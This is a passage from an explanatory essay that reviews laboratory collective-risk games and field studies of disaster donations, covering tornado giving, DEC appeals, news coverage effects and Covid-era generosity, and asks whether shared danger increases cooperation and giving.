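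The target is half of the group's €240, so an equal share is €20 each, or €2 a round. If everyone gives that much, each player keeps the other €20 for certain. If nobody gives, each player risks all €40 and keeps an average of €4 at a 90% risk of loss, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Sharing equally therefore leaves players with more on average only if the risk is above 50%. At 50% the averages are equal, and a player who dislikes gambling would rather share.

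Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, whatever the risk, because one player can put in at most €40 and can't save the group alone. When the risk is high, the game therefore resembles a stag hunt, and a higher risk lowers the trust needed to cooperate. Suppose a player has to choose at the start between giving €20 and giving nothing, and the group succeeds only if all six give. At a 90% risk, giving leaves her with €20 if the others all give and €2 on average if they don't, while giving nothing leaves her with €4 on average. Giving is therefore the better choice if the chance that all the others give is above 11%. If they decide independently, each of them must be about 64% likely to give. The chance that they all give must be above 67% at a 60% risk, and at a 50% risk she needs to be certain that they will.

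The results followed the risk:

| Chance of losing everything | Average sum kept if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 | Average group total | Share of the group's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 | €118 | 49% |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 | €92 | 38% |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 | €73 | 30% |

A ninefold increase in risk raised the average total contribution by only about 60%. The number of successful groups is a less reliable measure, because a few euros can decide whether a group reaches the target and there were only ten groups at each risk level. If the risk made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between five successes and one would occur about one time in seven, and a gap at least as large as the one between five and none about one time in thirty.

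Players facing a 10% risk gave far more than self-interest can explain. They put in about €12 each and ended with an average of about €25 after allowing for the risk, compared with €36 if nobody had given. Some may have hoped that the others would reach the target. People also give a lot early on in games without any danger, as the students in Weimann and colleagues' groups of 100 did. Perhaps, then, only the €45 difference between the lowest and highest totals was a response to danger, and the other €73 was the generosity people ordinarily show in laboratory games.

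### Who fills the gap?

Distrust can't be the only obstacle at a 90% risk, since a player needs so little trust to give. The group also has to settle who pays. At that risk a selfish player would pay up to €36 to save the group, because she keeps only €4 on average if it fails. Five such players could make up for one who gave nothing by paying €24 each, and four could make up for two by paying €30 each. At a 50% risk such a player would pay no more than €20, so the group couldn't make up for anyone. A higher risk makes it more tempting to hold back, because a player can count more on the others to pay for the rescue.

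*Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders* (Milinski and Innocenti, 2026) found many players doing just that. In early 2023, 540 students in Nottingham played the game at a 90% risk, with pounds instead of euros. A third of the 90 groups played the ordinary version. For the rest, a simulated climate disaster also struck in rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 if the group was behind schedule for the £120. In one version each disaster cost every member £1. In the other the cost rose from £1 to £4, £8 and finally £16. Avoiding these losses cost nothing extra, because the same money counted towards the final target.

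Contributions rose shortly before the disasters were due and then fell back. Only 9 of the 30 groups facing £1 losses and 12 of the 30 facing rising losses avoided all four losses. About the same share of groups reached the £120 target in all three versions. But the disasters made some players more cautious. Among groups that overshot the target, the average excess was £4.60 in the ordinary version, £6.77 with £1 losses and £8.57 with rising losses.

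To explain why the disasters made so little difference, Milinski and Innocenti divided the players by how much they gave in total. They call those who gave at least £20 fair players and those who gave less extortioners. The term "extortioners" comes from a 2012 paper by William Press and Freeman Dyson, who proved that in some repeated games one player can secure an unfair share and leave the other with no better reply than to give in. Of the 540 players, 190 were extortioners, with almost equal numbers in each version. More than half of the fair players who faced disasters gave more than £20 to make up for the extortioners. In one group with four extortioners, the other two players gave £40 and £28, so the one who gave £40 rescued the other five and kept nothing.

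The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) describes extortioners as a fixed type of person, around 40% of participants, whom nobody can discipline. The experiment does not establish that, since its players could not punish one another or even talk. The label is also loose, because in any group that finishes exactly on target, if one member gives more than £20, at least one other must give less and so counts as an extortioner. A player's first choice did predict her total moderately well, which is better evidence of a settled habit.

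The players also learned nothing new from these disasters, because they knew the target and the risk from the start. A real flood, by contrast, may convince people of a danger they had doubted.

### When nobody knows the target

Everyone in the collective-risk game knows that €120 is enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people don't know how much is enough. They put 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each group member 5 cents, and if the group bought too few, every member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group total and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

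Half the groups knew that they needed 150 chips, or 15 each. For the others, a spinning wheel picked the number after they had bought their chips, with any number from 100 to 200 equally likely. Eighteen of the 20 groups with a known target avoided the loss. In each of the two that didn't, a single member had bought far fewer chips than pledged. None of the 20 groups with an unknown target avoided the loss. Sixteen bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the best of the other four still faced an 80% risk. On average, the groups with an unknown target bought about 79 chips, half as many as those with a known target. In half the groups of each kind, the size of the loss was also uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20, and that made no clear difference.

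When the target is known and everyone else buys 15 chips, a student's own 15 decide whether the group reaches it, so she pays €6 to avoid losing €15. When the wheel picks the target, each chip between 100 and 200 lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. The chip also pays her 5 cents, so she gets back 20 cents on a chip that costs €1. The ten members together get back €2, so they would all be best off with 200 chips, but each does better by leaving the €1 chips to the others. This turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. A selfish Fargo resident would stay at home for the same reason if every sandbag cut the risk by the same tiny amount.

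Students also kept their pledges less often when the target was unknown. About four-fifths of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged, while 98% of students with a known target bought at least as many as they had pledged. Students with an unknown target proposed higher group totals, 167 chips on average, but their groups bought less than half that number.

In a second experiment, published in 2014, the same two economists varied how uncertain the target was. Groups often succeeded when the range of possible targets was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide. Theory predicts such a dividing line. With the payoffs of the 2012 experiment, a €1 chip returns at least €1 to its buyer only if the possible targets span fewer than about 16 chips. A better flood forecast could therefore raise contributions even if the danger stayed the same.

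An unknown target is one case of a wider problem, which is how a group's remaining risk changes with the amount it gives. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, showed that this relationship can decide whether cooperation is feasible at all. Suppose that in Milinski's game the 90% risk fell in a straight line to zero as the account filled up to €120. Selfish players would give only about €4 each, leaving the risk at 73%, although the group would do best if each gave about €19. They would give the €4 without having to trust anyone. A sharp target can bring in far more, but only if people know where it is and expect one another to contribute.

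### Promises and unequal players

Barrett and Dannenberg's students could exchange pledges, which Milinski's players in 2008 could not, and protection cost them less. Either difference could explain why they did so much better with a known target. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, tested pledges directly with 240 students, who played the collective-risk game at a 50% risk of loss. The computer chose everyone's contributions in the first three rounds. In half the groups, it contributed €2 a round for each player. In the rest, it contributed €4 a round for three players and nothing for the other three, leaving three poor players with €28 each and three rich ones with €40 each. In half the groups of each kind, players could also make two non-binding pledges about how much they would give.

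Without pledges, 5 of the 10 groups whose players had equal means reached the target, as did 2 of the 10 groups with unequal means. With pledges, 7 equal and 6 unequal groups reached it. Pledges seem to have helped the unequal groups most, but with so few groups the evidence is modest. By the economists' own test, if pledges had no effect, a rise at least as large as the one from two successes to six would happen by chance about one time in twelve.

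Even the equal groups without pledges succeeded more often than Milinski's groups at the same risk, of which only one in ten did. The compulsory start could be the reason. By the fourth round each player had €34 left and the account already held €36. If every player gave another €14, each would keep €20 for certain, compared with an average of €17 if they all stopped. The money already contributed was gone either way, so it now made more financial sense to finish. Volunteers might likewise be more willing to help build a dike if the government had already paid for part of it.

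Among the unequal groups, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in the fourth round in groups that succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. By the end, rich and poor players in successful groups had each contributed about €20, while in failing groups the rich had contributed about €13 and the poor €18. Early contributions from rich players may have shown the poor that the target was within reach, but groups with generous rich members may also have been more generous throughout. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players and 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should give more in the later rounds.

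Players can also differ in how much danger they face. In *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2025) gave each member of a group of four £10 and set a target of £24 in total contributions. If the group failed, two members had a 50% chance of losing what they had left and the other two a 90% chance. At a 50% risk, a selfish player would rather give nothing and have £5 on average than give an equal share of £6 and keep £4. At 90%, giving nothing would leave her with £1 on average, so she would rather give the £6. Yet players facing the two risks gave similar amounts.

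That result doesn't fit well with the idea that people contribute according to their own risk. Most players may instead have based their contributions on the equal share or on what the others were doing. A 2022 experiment by Reindl did find that more vulnerable players gave more, but its players differed in how much they would lose, not in how likely they were to lose it.

When a lottery assigned the players' risk, 76% of the groups reached the target, compared with 40% when the risk depended on how well each player had done in a task. People were less willing to contribute when the most endangered members had, in a sense, earned their higher risk, much as taxpayers are less willing to support someone they blame for being poor.

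### Danger that giving cannot avert

In all these games contributions make players safer, so a rise in giving could come from self-interest, concern for others, or both. One way to separate these motives is to expose players to a danger that their contributions can't reduce. If danger itself makes people more willing to help, they should still give more.

Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events*, recruited 1,280 American adults online and put them in groups of 40. Each player had about 60 points and could put up to 20 into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally, so a player got back only a twentieth of each point they gave. Some groups faced no risk, while in others each player had a 2.5% chance of losing 40 points. Depending on the version, members faced this risk independently, all lost together,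 or exactly one member, chosen at random, lost. Players gave an average of 11.8 points out of a possible 20 when there was no risk and slightly more when there was, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The experiment was large enough to detect a rise in contributions of about 15%. But the threat was probably too small to make players cooperate more. Forty points were worth 80 pence, so a 2.5% chance of losing them cost a player 2 pence on average.

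Earlier experiments with higher risks gave mixed results, according to Bilancini and colleagues. In Corazzini and Sugden (2011), players had a 67% chance of losing a round's earnings, and they gave more when the whole group kept or lost its earnings together than when chance decided separately for each player. Vesely and Wengström (2025), in *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas*, found no difference between shared and individual risk. They had 160 people in Vienna play two runs of ten rounds in groups of four. In the risky versions, a round's earnings had a 75% chance of being worth nothing and a 25% chance of being worth four times as much, regardless of what anyone gave. Contributions started at about the same level with and without risk. They then fell in the groups without risk, as they usually do, but hardly fell in the risky groups during the first run.

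This looks more like a delay in the usual decline in contributions than increased solidarity. Players may take longer to learn that free-riding pays when their earnings depend mostly on luck. This explanation also fits the result of Bilancini and colleagues, whose players made only one choice, so their contributions had no time to diverge.

An extra risk could even make people give less, because giving without knowing whether others will is itself a risk, and people who already face one risk may not want to take another. Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025) tested this with 312 people in Bonn in *Cooperative climate action under background risk*. They added to the collective-risk game a 20% chance of losing everything even if the group reached its target. Fifteen of 17 groups reached the target without this added risk, 15 of 17 did with it, and 17 of 18 did when payoffs were also raised to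 make up for it. In all three conditions, groups contributed between 121 and 122 tokens on average.

These figures are weak evidence about how willing people are to give. Almost all groups reached 120 tokens and had no reason to go beyond that, so the experiment could hardly show a rise. In the first round, groups facing the extra danger gave about 13 tokens and the others 11, which hints at one. The researchers also used the tokens to buy real carbon permits, which may have encouraged players to give regardless of the danger.

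The electric-shock experiment by Lojowska and colleagues remains the best laboratory evidence that danger makes people less inclined to free-ride, because its players expected pain, while players in the other experiments expected at worst to go home with less money.

### Rivals and false alarms

In De Jaegher and Hoyer's model, an enemy differs from a storm because it looks for gaps. Simply thinking of a danger as an enemy may also matter. Barclay and Benard tested this in *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation* by changing only the story. They had 120 people in Ontario play 20 rounds in groups of three. Each player got 50 or 80 laboratory dollars a round to keep or put in a shared pot, which the computer multiplied by 1.5 and shared out. The computer also drew a risk, from 0 to 100%, that the group would fail and lose its earnings from that round and the one before.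 Every dollar in the pot cut the risk by half a percentage point. The two versions of the instructions differed in fewer than 6% of their words. One told groups that their firm might run out of money to operate, and the other that rival firms might outcompete it, with half the groups getting each version.

Players gave an extra 0.24 percentage points of their money for each percentage point increase in risk, so a rise from 10% to 90% would add about 19 points. The gap between Milinski's groups at those two levels was also 19 points, though the games are so different that the match may be a coincidence.

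Players who had read about rivals gave about 7 points more than those who had not. The difference shrank as the risk rose and disappeared near the highest risk levels. If the same holds outside the laboratory, people should give more to resist an invading army than a flood when the danger is moderate, but about as much when it is close to certain. A rival may make no difference even at moderate risk. In an experiment by Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), a target raised giving, but players gave no more when a competing group's contributions set the target.

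Players saw only an announced figure for the risk, not the true one, and each could secretly raise or lower that figure by five points per dollar, spending up to ten dollars. Players of both ranks paid to raise it in almost every round. In groups that had read about rivals, but not in the other groups, the member with 80 dollars, who could lose that position to another member, spent more of her money on exaggeration than the others did.

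Exaggerating the risk was slightly profitable. The high earners spent about $1.50 a round on it, which raised the announced risk by 7.5 points and drew about $1.80 more from the other two players. The exaggerator got back only 90 cents of that through the pot. The rest of her gain came from a lower risk of failure and from facing rivals for her position who had kept less for themselves. The players responded to the announced risk even though they knew others could alter it, unlike De Jaegher and Hoyer's citizens, who learn to ignore a government that always announces an enemy.

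### A way out alone

Nobody in the games so far can escape the loss without the group. Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, let people solve a shared problem either alone or together. According to Scientific American's *How We Roll*, the players had a "remarkable tendency" to waste resources on solving it alone, and Gross compares them to people who rely on private cars instead of public transport. In the village-dam experiment that Gross and colleagues published a year later, groups likewise stopped paying for the shared dam as private ones became cheaper.

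The collective-risk game shows why people might pay extra to escape alone. Suppose that each of Milinski's players could buy complete safety for €25, which is €5 more than an equal share, but could not afford to do that and contribute a share too. A player who buys safety keeps €15 for certain. In the simplified version, where the group succeeds only if all six contribute, joining in at a 90% risk now makes sense only if she sees at least a 72% chance that the other five will too. Without the option to buy safety, an 11% chance was enough. If all six buy their own safety, the group spends €150, when €120 would have protected everyone.

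When people can escape, a greater danger also gives them less reason to contribute. At a 70% risk she would need a 64% chance that the others will give to make contributing worthwhile, and at a 100% risk she would need 75%. The danger no longer threatens people who escape, but it makes contributing worse if the others don't give. When nobody can escape, that temptation is gone, which is one reason to expect people to contribute more against an unavoidable danger than against one they can flee, even if it is no larger.

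### Playing for €40 and for one's life

At a 90% risk of loss, the collective-risk game resembles a total threat in one respect. Players whose group misses the target will probably lose everything they have in the game, so holding money back does them little good. Half of Milinski's groups still missed the target at that risk, but they were risking money the experimenters had only just given them.

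Protection is also very expensive in the game, since players must give up half of their money to save the other half. The Fargo volunteer described earlier gave $150 worth of work to help protect a $200,000 house. If Milinski's target had been €12 instead of €120, an equal share would have cost €2, and equal sharing would have left players better off on average at any risk above 5%. Experiments may therefore understate how readily people contribute against a total threat when protection is cheap.

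The experiments may equally overstate it. Each of Milinski's players provided a sixth of the defence, knew exactly how much was enough and saw what the others had done after every round. When Barrett and Dannenberg took away only the knowledge of the target, cooperation collapsed in groups of ten. A city has no fixed target either, and each resident's share is thousands of times smaller. The experiments don't show whether cheap protection outweighs these disadvantages.

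Comparisons between versions of the game are more trustworthy than the total contributions, because whatever makes people unusually generous or stingy in a laboratory should affect every version alike. Even so, Martin and colleagues found that 92 of the studies in their review used only students. Two studies compared what people gave in a game with what the same people gave to cut real carbon emissions, and both suggest that the game predicts real giving poorly. The review also cites an experiment by Schütze and Wichardt (2025) in which players who contributed effort instead of money contributed less and free-rode more. Games played with money may therefore be a poor guide to public goods that require labor, such as a sandbag wall.

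Larger sums would make the games only somewhat more like real threats. A student who loses €40, or even €4,000, can earn more later, but someone who dies when a dike fails cannot. Selfishness alone should make a person who expects to die if the dike fails willing to give almost everything, provided the gift makes enough difference to whether it holds. Fear might make that person give even more, or run away, but researchers cannot make students fear for their lives to find out.

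## Do disasters add to giving by people who are not in danger?

A woman who sees a flood on the news and sends $50 to its victims is in no danger herself. If donors like her give much more after a disaster, shared danger can't explain the whole increase. But a flood charity's donation totals can't show whether her $50 was extra or whether she would otherwise have given it to another cause or at another time.

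### Gifts from the rest of the state

Tornadoes come close to an experiment on outside donors, because nobody can predict where they will strike and each one wrecks only a narrow strip of land. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2020) studied how the charitable deductions on household tax returns, totalled by ZIP Code (postal district), changed after the 327 American tornadoes that killed at least one person between 2002 and 2017. Their main result concerns ZIP Codes in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, because people closer in may have lost income or given food and labour that never appears on a tax return. Berrebi, Karlinsky and Yonah (2021) found that after disasters gifts fell inside the stricken area and rose nearby, so combining the two areas could hide both changes.

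The economists compared each district's giving in years when a deadly tornado struck elsewhere in the state with its giving in other years. They then compared that difference with changes over the same years in districts of similar income. This removes the effect of events such as a stock market boom, which would raise giving in all these districts.

The tax returns show whether disaster gifts add to other giving or replace it, because households can deduct gifts to any registered charity. A household that moved $200 of its usual $600 to a flood appeal would still report $600. In the districts that Deryugina and Marx studied, total reported giving rose by about $2.2 million for each tornado death. The death count here is a measure of the tornado's overall severity, since each extra death goes with about eight more injuries and $18.5 million more damage.

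The margin of error for this figure runs from less than $0.1 million to more than $4 million. A version of the paper from three months earlier, which covered only donors 20 to 100 miles away, put the rise at just over $1 million. The first death seems to increase donations much more than later deaths do, so donations do not rise in proportion to the damage.

Charities' accounts show a similar pattern. Charities within 20 miles of a tornado's path took in roughly $740,000 more per death, while charities in the outside donors' districts took in no less than usual. In the earlier version of their paper, Deryugina and Marx calculated that at most 16% of the money sent to tornado victims could have come out of gifts to the donors' local charities.

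The tax data cover only the roughly 30% of households that itemized their deductions, and richer households were more likely to itemize. Households that itemize make about 84% of individual donations, so the result covers most of the money given but may not hold for poorer families, who may have less room to add a gift. The data would also count a gift as new if the household made up for it by giving less the following year.

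When a tornado struck donors' own state, giving rose about as much among those up to 500 miles away as among those closer. Giving did not clearly rise after tornadoes in other states. This counts against the explanation that people outside the tornado's path gave because they feared being next, since someone just over the state border faces much the same risk. Deryugina and Marx suggest that local news coverage or fellow feeling for people in one's own state could explain the difference.

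This fits De Alessi's account, in which people care about others as much as before and give more because the need has grown. But the sums are small compared with a day spent filling sandbags. In a state of five million people, $2.2 million is 44 cents each.

### Money that moves

Some of the money given to disaster victims seems to come from political donations, which charitable deductions leave out. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues (2024), in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, compared American Red Cross records with federal records of political donations. In the six weeks after a natural disaster abroad, gifts to the Red Cross rose by 34.9% and political donations fell by 18.8%. At average levels of giving, each extra dollar for the Red Cross went with a fall of 42 cents in political donations. If donors behaved the same way after tornadoes, about $0.9 million of the $2.2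 million per death would have come from political donations, leaving $1.3 million of added giving.

An online experiment with 3,000 people found a similar ratio between the fall in political giving and the rise in charitable giving. In a 2021 version of their paper, Yildirim and colleagues report that they had people choose between giving to the Red Cross, giving to political candidates and keeping the money. Reminding them of the Red Cross's mission raised charitable giving by 4.6 percentage points and lowered political giving by 1.8 points. In the records of real donations, neither kind of giving changed in the weeks before a disaster. Spending on groceries and lottery tickets barely moved afterwards, which suggests that the disasters did not change household spending in general.

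The size of the political effect is much less certain than its direction. The 2021 version put the fall in political donations at 7.4%, less than half the later figure. Six weeks is also a short period, and some donors may have given to their candidate later. The economists think both kinds of gift produce the same warm glow, so one can replace the other. A simpler possibility is that a disaster pushes politics out of the news and people forget to give to candidates.

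*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) uses five years of daily records, which make timing easier to study. The records cover more than 100,000 British donors who gave to 80,000 charities through accounts with the Charities Aid Foundation. The study follows six appeals by the Disasters Emergency Committee (DEC), through which the leading British aid charities raise money together on television and radio. All six were for disasters and humanitarian crises abroad, so the donors were not in danger.

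The table shows the change in weekly gifts, compared with ordinary weeks, after the launch of an appeal:

| Weeks after launch | The appeal charities | All other charities |
|---|---|---|
| First five | +381% | +10% |
| Next five | +54% | −6% |
| Next five | +12% | −4% |
| Next five | +4% (could be chance) | −3% (could be chance) |

Donations to the aid charities rose and did not fall below normal later. Other charities gained at first and then lost about as much, so the appeals had caused some of their gifts to arrive a few weeks early. Over the whole 20 weeks, total giving was almost 7% higher than usual.

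Scharf and colleagues estimate that the income of other charities fell by 0.8%, but the standard error in their appendix makes anything from a 4% fall to a 2.5% rise plausible. According to Scharf and colleagues, a fall of only 4.5% would have cancelled the whole gain, because these charities normally receive far more than the aid charities. A 2% fall would mean that nearly half of the money for disaster victims had come from other causes. Gifts to health charities did fall, by about 5% over the 20 weeks.

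A disaster abroad can raise donations to other charities, such as a local hospice, for a month. Scharf and colleagues suggest that an appeal makes giving feel more rewarding for a while, so donors do more of their giving while the feeling lasts, including some to their usual causes, and give less to those causes afterwards. Convenience explains little of the increase. Among donors who gave to both disaster and other charities within five weeks of an appeal, 42% did so on the same day, compared with 52% at other times. The appeal also didn't simply remind everyone of charity, because other charities gained only from people who at some point gave to a disaster.

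These donors are unusually generous. Just over half would rank in the top tenth of British donors, and they gave an average of about £279 a month, against £33 for donors in a national survey. They could top up their accounts, and their total giving rose, even though the money already in the accounts could go only to charity and an appeal might simply have diverted it from other charities.

Both the number of gifts to the aid charities and the average gift grew. If the crisis had raised giving only because more people noticed the appeal, as the sceptic says it might, there would have been more gifts of about the usual size. The larger gifts suggest that people were also more willing to give, unless the extra donors were richer.

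But a disaster may not be necessary to increase total giving. Scharf and colleagues also studied Britain's two big annual charity telethons, which each raise £50 million to £100 million, about as much as most DEC appeals. The need that the telethons raise money for is no greater than it was the week before, yet total giving also rose after them. Other charities received more too, and they did not lose that gain later.

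### What reaches the news

In May 1999 a storm killed 278 people in India on the same day that a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size had hit India when there was less other news. The networks covered that one, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released relief money.

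Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether the two storms were typical, using about 5,000 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. Worse disasters get both more news coverage and more relief, so the two would rise together even if coverage had no effect on relief. To isolate the effect of coverage, they looked at what else was happening at the time. The Olympic Games, for example, take up time on the evening news but don't make an earthquake in Peru any less deadly. If victims are less likely to get relief during the Games, the most plausible reason is the reduced coverage.

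*Natural disasters and news media bias* (2017), a post on an economics blog, quotes estimates of how competing news affects American disaster relief. When the day's three biggest stories took up 2.4 minutes more than usual, a disaster was four percentage points less likely to reach the news and three points less likely to bring American relief. These are large changes, because networks covered only about 10% of disasters and the government helped in about 20%. The effect was strongest for moderate disasters, which make the news only when there is little other news.

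Officials spending tax money made those decisions. Voters may have pressed them to act, or they may have wanted credit for helping people whom viewers had just seen, and Eisensee and Strömberg could not tell which. In *Media Coverage and Charitable Giving After the 2004 Tsunami*, Brown and Minty (2006) studied private gifts, using daily online donations to eight American relief agencies for 100 days after the Indian Ocean tsunami, which left nearly 230,000 people dead or missing. An extra minute on the nightly television news raised an agency's gifts that day by 13.2% of its daily average, and an extra 700-word story in the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal* raised them by 18.2%.

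Record donations are news, so giving could also have increased coverage. To check, Brown and Minty used only the part of the coverage that rose and fell with news of the Iraq war, which had no connection with the tsunami, and got nearly the same result. With more coverage, however, gifts to some agencies stayed flat or fell. Donations also jumped on 31 December and 31 January, the original and extended deadlines for deducting the gift from 2004 taxes, so at least some donors were thinking about their taxes as well as the disaster.

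Americans gave about $1.92 billion to victims of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami but only $150 million after the earthquake in Pakistan the following year, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Drives Disaster Donations*. The earthquake killed more than 70,000 people, roughly a third of the tsunami's toll, but donations were about a thirteenth as large. The tsunami struck in a week when Congress was away and many people were at home watching television, and little other news competed with it for coverage.

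Two disasters can also compete for the same donors. In May 2008 an earthquake struck Wenchuan in China shortly after a cyclone devastated Myanmar. Brown and Wong, in *Does the Type of News Coverage Influence Donations to Disaster Relief?*, found that gifts for China seemed to come partly at the expense of gifts for Myanmar. Among news stories about Myanmar, those about events raised giving strongly, while human-interest stories and those about institutions had no visible effect.

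### Earthquakes and famines

If giving depends on events, a need that builds up over months is at a disadvantage. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that for every person killed by a volcano, 40,000 would have to die in a drought for the two disasters to have the same chance of appearing on American television news. Coverage still seems to favour sudden events. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found that in 135 million articles published since 2016, foreign media covered earthquakes and wildfires heavily, and floods and droughts much less.

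Donations show a similar gap. In 2005 relief groups struggled to raise money for a famine in Niger. The Honolulu Advertiser reported a United Nations figure of six million deaths from hunger that year, almost 25 times as many as the tsunami had caused. Patrick Rooney, who studied giving at Indiana University, said of famines, "It's horrific, but it happens very slowly."

Slow disasters can still attract large donations. In 2017 a DEC appeal for 16 million people facing starvation in East Africa raised £50 million in three weeks (Lake (2017), *£50 million donated to DEC East Africa Crisis Appeal in three weeks*). The telethons also raise large sums for long-term poverty. Both had hours of broadcasting and celebrity support, so slow disasters may usually raise less mostly because they get less attention. Donors may also hold back from famines, as they do from ordinary charity, because the need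 never ends.

Comparisons between appeals are biased. Sarah Smith, an economist who co-wrote *Lift and Shift*, explained in the American Economic Association's *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022) that the DEC launches an appeal only when it expects people to respond. Slow crises that would have raised little may therefore never get an appeal, which would make people seem more willing to give to slow crises than they are.

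Donations to disaster appeals rise less than proportionally with the number of deaths. In the Economics Observatory's *Charitable donations*, Smith reports that an appeal for a natural disaster raised 3 to 4% more when the number of deaths was 10% higher. At that rate, an appeal for a disaster that killed twice as many people but affected the same number would raise only about a quarter to a third more. This fits warm glow, the satisfaction of giving itself, better than concern for the outcome alone.

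### Earthquakes and wars

British appeals give little support to the common belief that natural disasters attract more generosity than wars. People presumably believe this because nobody can blame the victims of an earthquake. Since 1968, Disasters Emergency Committee (DEC) appeals have raised an average of £39.2 million for natural disasters and £26.8 million for wars and other human causes, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the 2004 tsunami, the average for natural disasters drops to £28.6 million. These averages include only the appeals the committee chose to launch, and it may launch one for a war only when it thinks the public will overlook the politics.

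Recent totals vary enormously within each kind. Those below come from the Economics Observatory, the DEC's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) and two announcements about the earthquakes in Venezuela:

| Appeal | Cause | Raised |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, December 2021 | Hunger after decades of war | £30 million in about three months |
| Ukraine, March 2022 | Invasion | £446.3 million |
| Turkey and Syria, February 2023 | Earthquakes | £163.8 million |
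| Middle East, October 2024 | War | £66.9 million by August 2026 |
| Myanmar, April 2025 | Earthquake | £28.2 million by August 2026 |
| Venezuela, July 2026 | Earthquakes | £15 million in two weeks |

The DEC's *Venezuela Earthquake Appeal* (2026) reports that the appeal had raised £7 million by the day after its launch, including £2 million in matching money from the government. One of its broadcasts went out just before an England match at the football World Cup. A big sporting event can take airtime away from a disaster, as the Olympics did on American television, but it can also give an appeal an audience. Fundraising then slowed, and the DEC announced a total of £15 million after two weeks.

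These totals count only gifts to the appeals, so they don't measure how much of the money was new. Nobody has yet published a study of the 2025 and 2026 appeals like the one Scharf and colleagues made of the earlier six. Their 7% figure is the best available guide, but it comes from unusually generous people.

Ukraine raised more than all the other appeals in the table combined. Smith points to the scale of the war and the almost constant coverage. Nearness alone doesn't explain the total, since earlier appeals for disasters in Europe had raised, if anything, less than those for Asia and Africa. On the first day of a British scheme for housing refugees, 100,000 people also signed up to take in a Ukrainian family, a far bigger commitment than a text-message donation. But Ukraine may not be a pure case of giving by people who are not in danger, because some donors may have feared that a Russian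 victory would endanger them too, even though Russia had not attacked Britain. The totals don't show how many people gave out of fear and how many out of sympathy.

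## Do people who share the danger give more?

Covid-19 put donors and recipients in the same danger. In March 2020 Britain's health service called for volunteers, and more than 750,000 people, between 1% and 2% of adults, applied in less than a week. That spring Tom Moore, aged 100, raised over £38 million for health service charities by walking laps of his garden. In the same weeks, shoppers stripped the shelves of toilet paper and face masks. These examples don't show whether people become more generous overall when they face a threat themselves, so researchers have compared places the virus had reached with places it had not.

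### When the deaths came close

Fridman, Gershon and Gneezy (2022), in *Increased generosity under COVID-19 threat*, studied 696,942 gifts that Americans made between 2016 and 2020 through Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities. They counted a county as threatened in any month when someone there died of Covid. In March 2020, gifts were higher than a year earlier in 78% of the threatened counties and in 55% of the others. People in the other counties saw the same national news and may have been frightened too, so the gap reflects only the added effect of nearby deaths. When the researchers compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for nationwide changes from month to month, gifts through the site were about 30% higher when people were dying locally.

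Giving rose by similar amounts where the death rate was low (32%), medium (29%) and high (33%). If people gave in proportion to the need, or to their own chance of dying, giving should have risen much more where the death rate was high. Likewise, the first tornado death seems to raise donations more than later ones do.

The same researchers had 1,003 Americans play a sharing game once a month from March to August 2020. Each had $10 to divide with an anonymous stranger. They gave away $2.92 on average, and 24 to 38 cents more when people in their own county were dying of Covid. Only a tenth of the players lived in a county with Covid deaths when the study began, so the researchers could observe most of them before deaths reached their county, though not before the pandemic. Giving money to a random stranger does not protect the giver from the virus, so the increase supports the view that danger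 makes people more willing to help, but it is less than 4% of the $10.

Deaths also brought lockdowns and local headlines, which Fridman and colleagues accept may have raised giving instead. Adena and Harke (2022), in *COVID-19 and pro-sociality*, tried to isolate the effect of attention. On Monday evenings over 21 weeks in 2020, they gave people in England £1 each to divide between themselves and the charity Save the Children. Half the participants read an appeal with an extra paragraph on how the pandemic was harming children, and they gave about 5 pence more than the others, who gave 57 pence on average.

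People also gave more when their own area had a larger share of England's Covid cases. In the strictest comparison, between people who lived in the same area but took part in different weeks, donations were 11 pence higher for each extra percentage point of the country's cases. A percentage point is a big change, because the average of England's 149 areas had only two-thirds of a percentage point. Donations were another 4 or 5 pence higher for every ten more news articles about a local outbreak. People who had the pandemic on their minds gave more when asked, and because everybody in the experiment received an appeal, these increases can't come from more people noticing that a charity wanted money.

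Fear for oneself may work differently from attention. Adena and Harke cite an experiment by Abel, Byker and Carpenter (2021) that corrected people's beliefs about their own risk of dying from Covid. The correction did not change donations to a Covid fund, but people spent less time learning how to protect the elderly. Information about the risk to older people partly offset this drop. People who overestimate their own danger may therefore take more trouble to protect others without giving more money.

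### Donors who lost something

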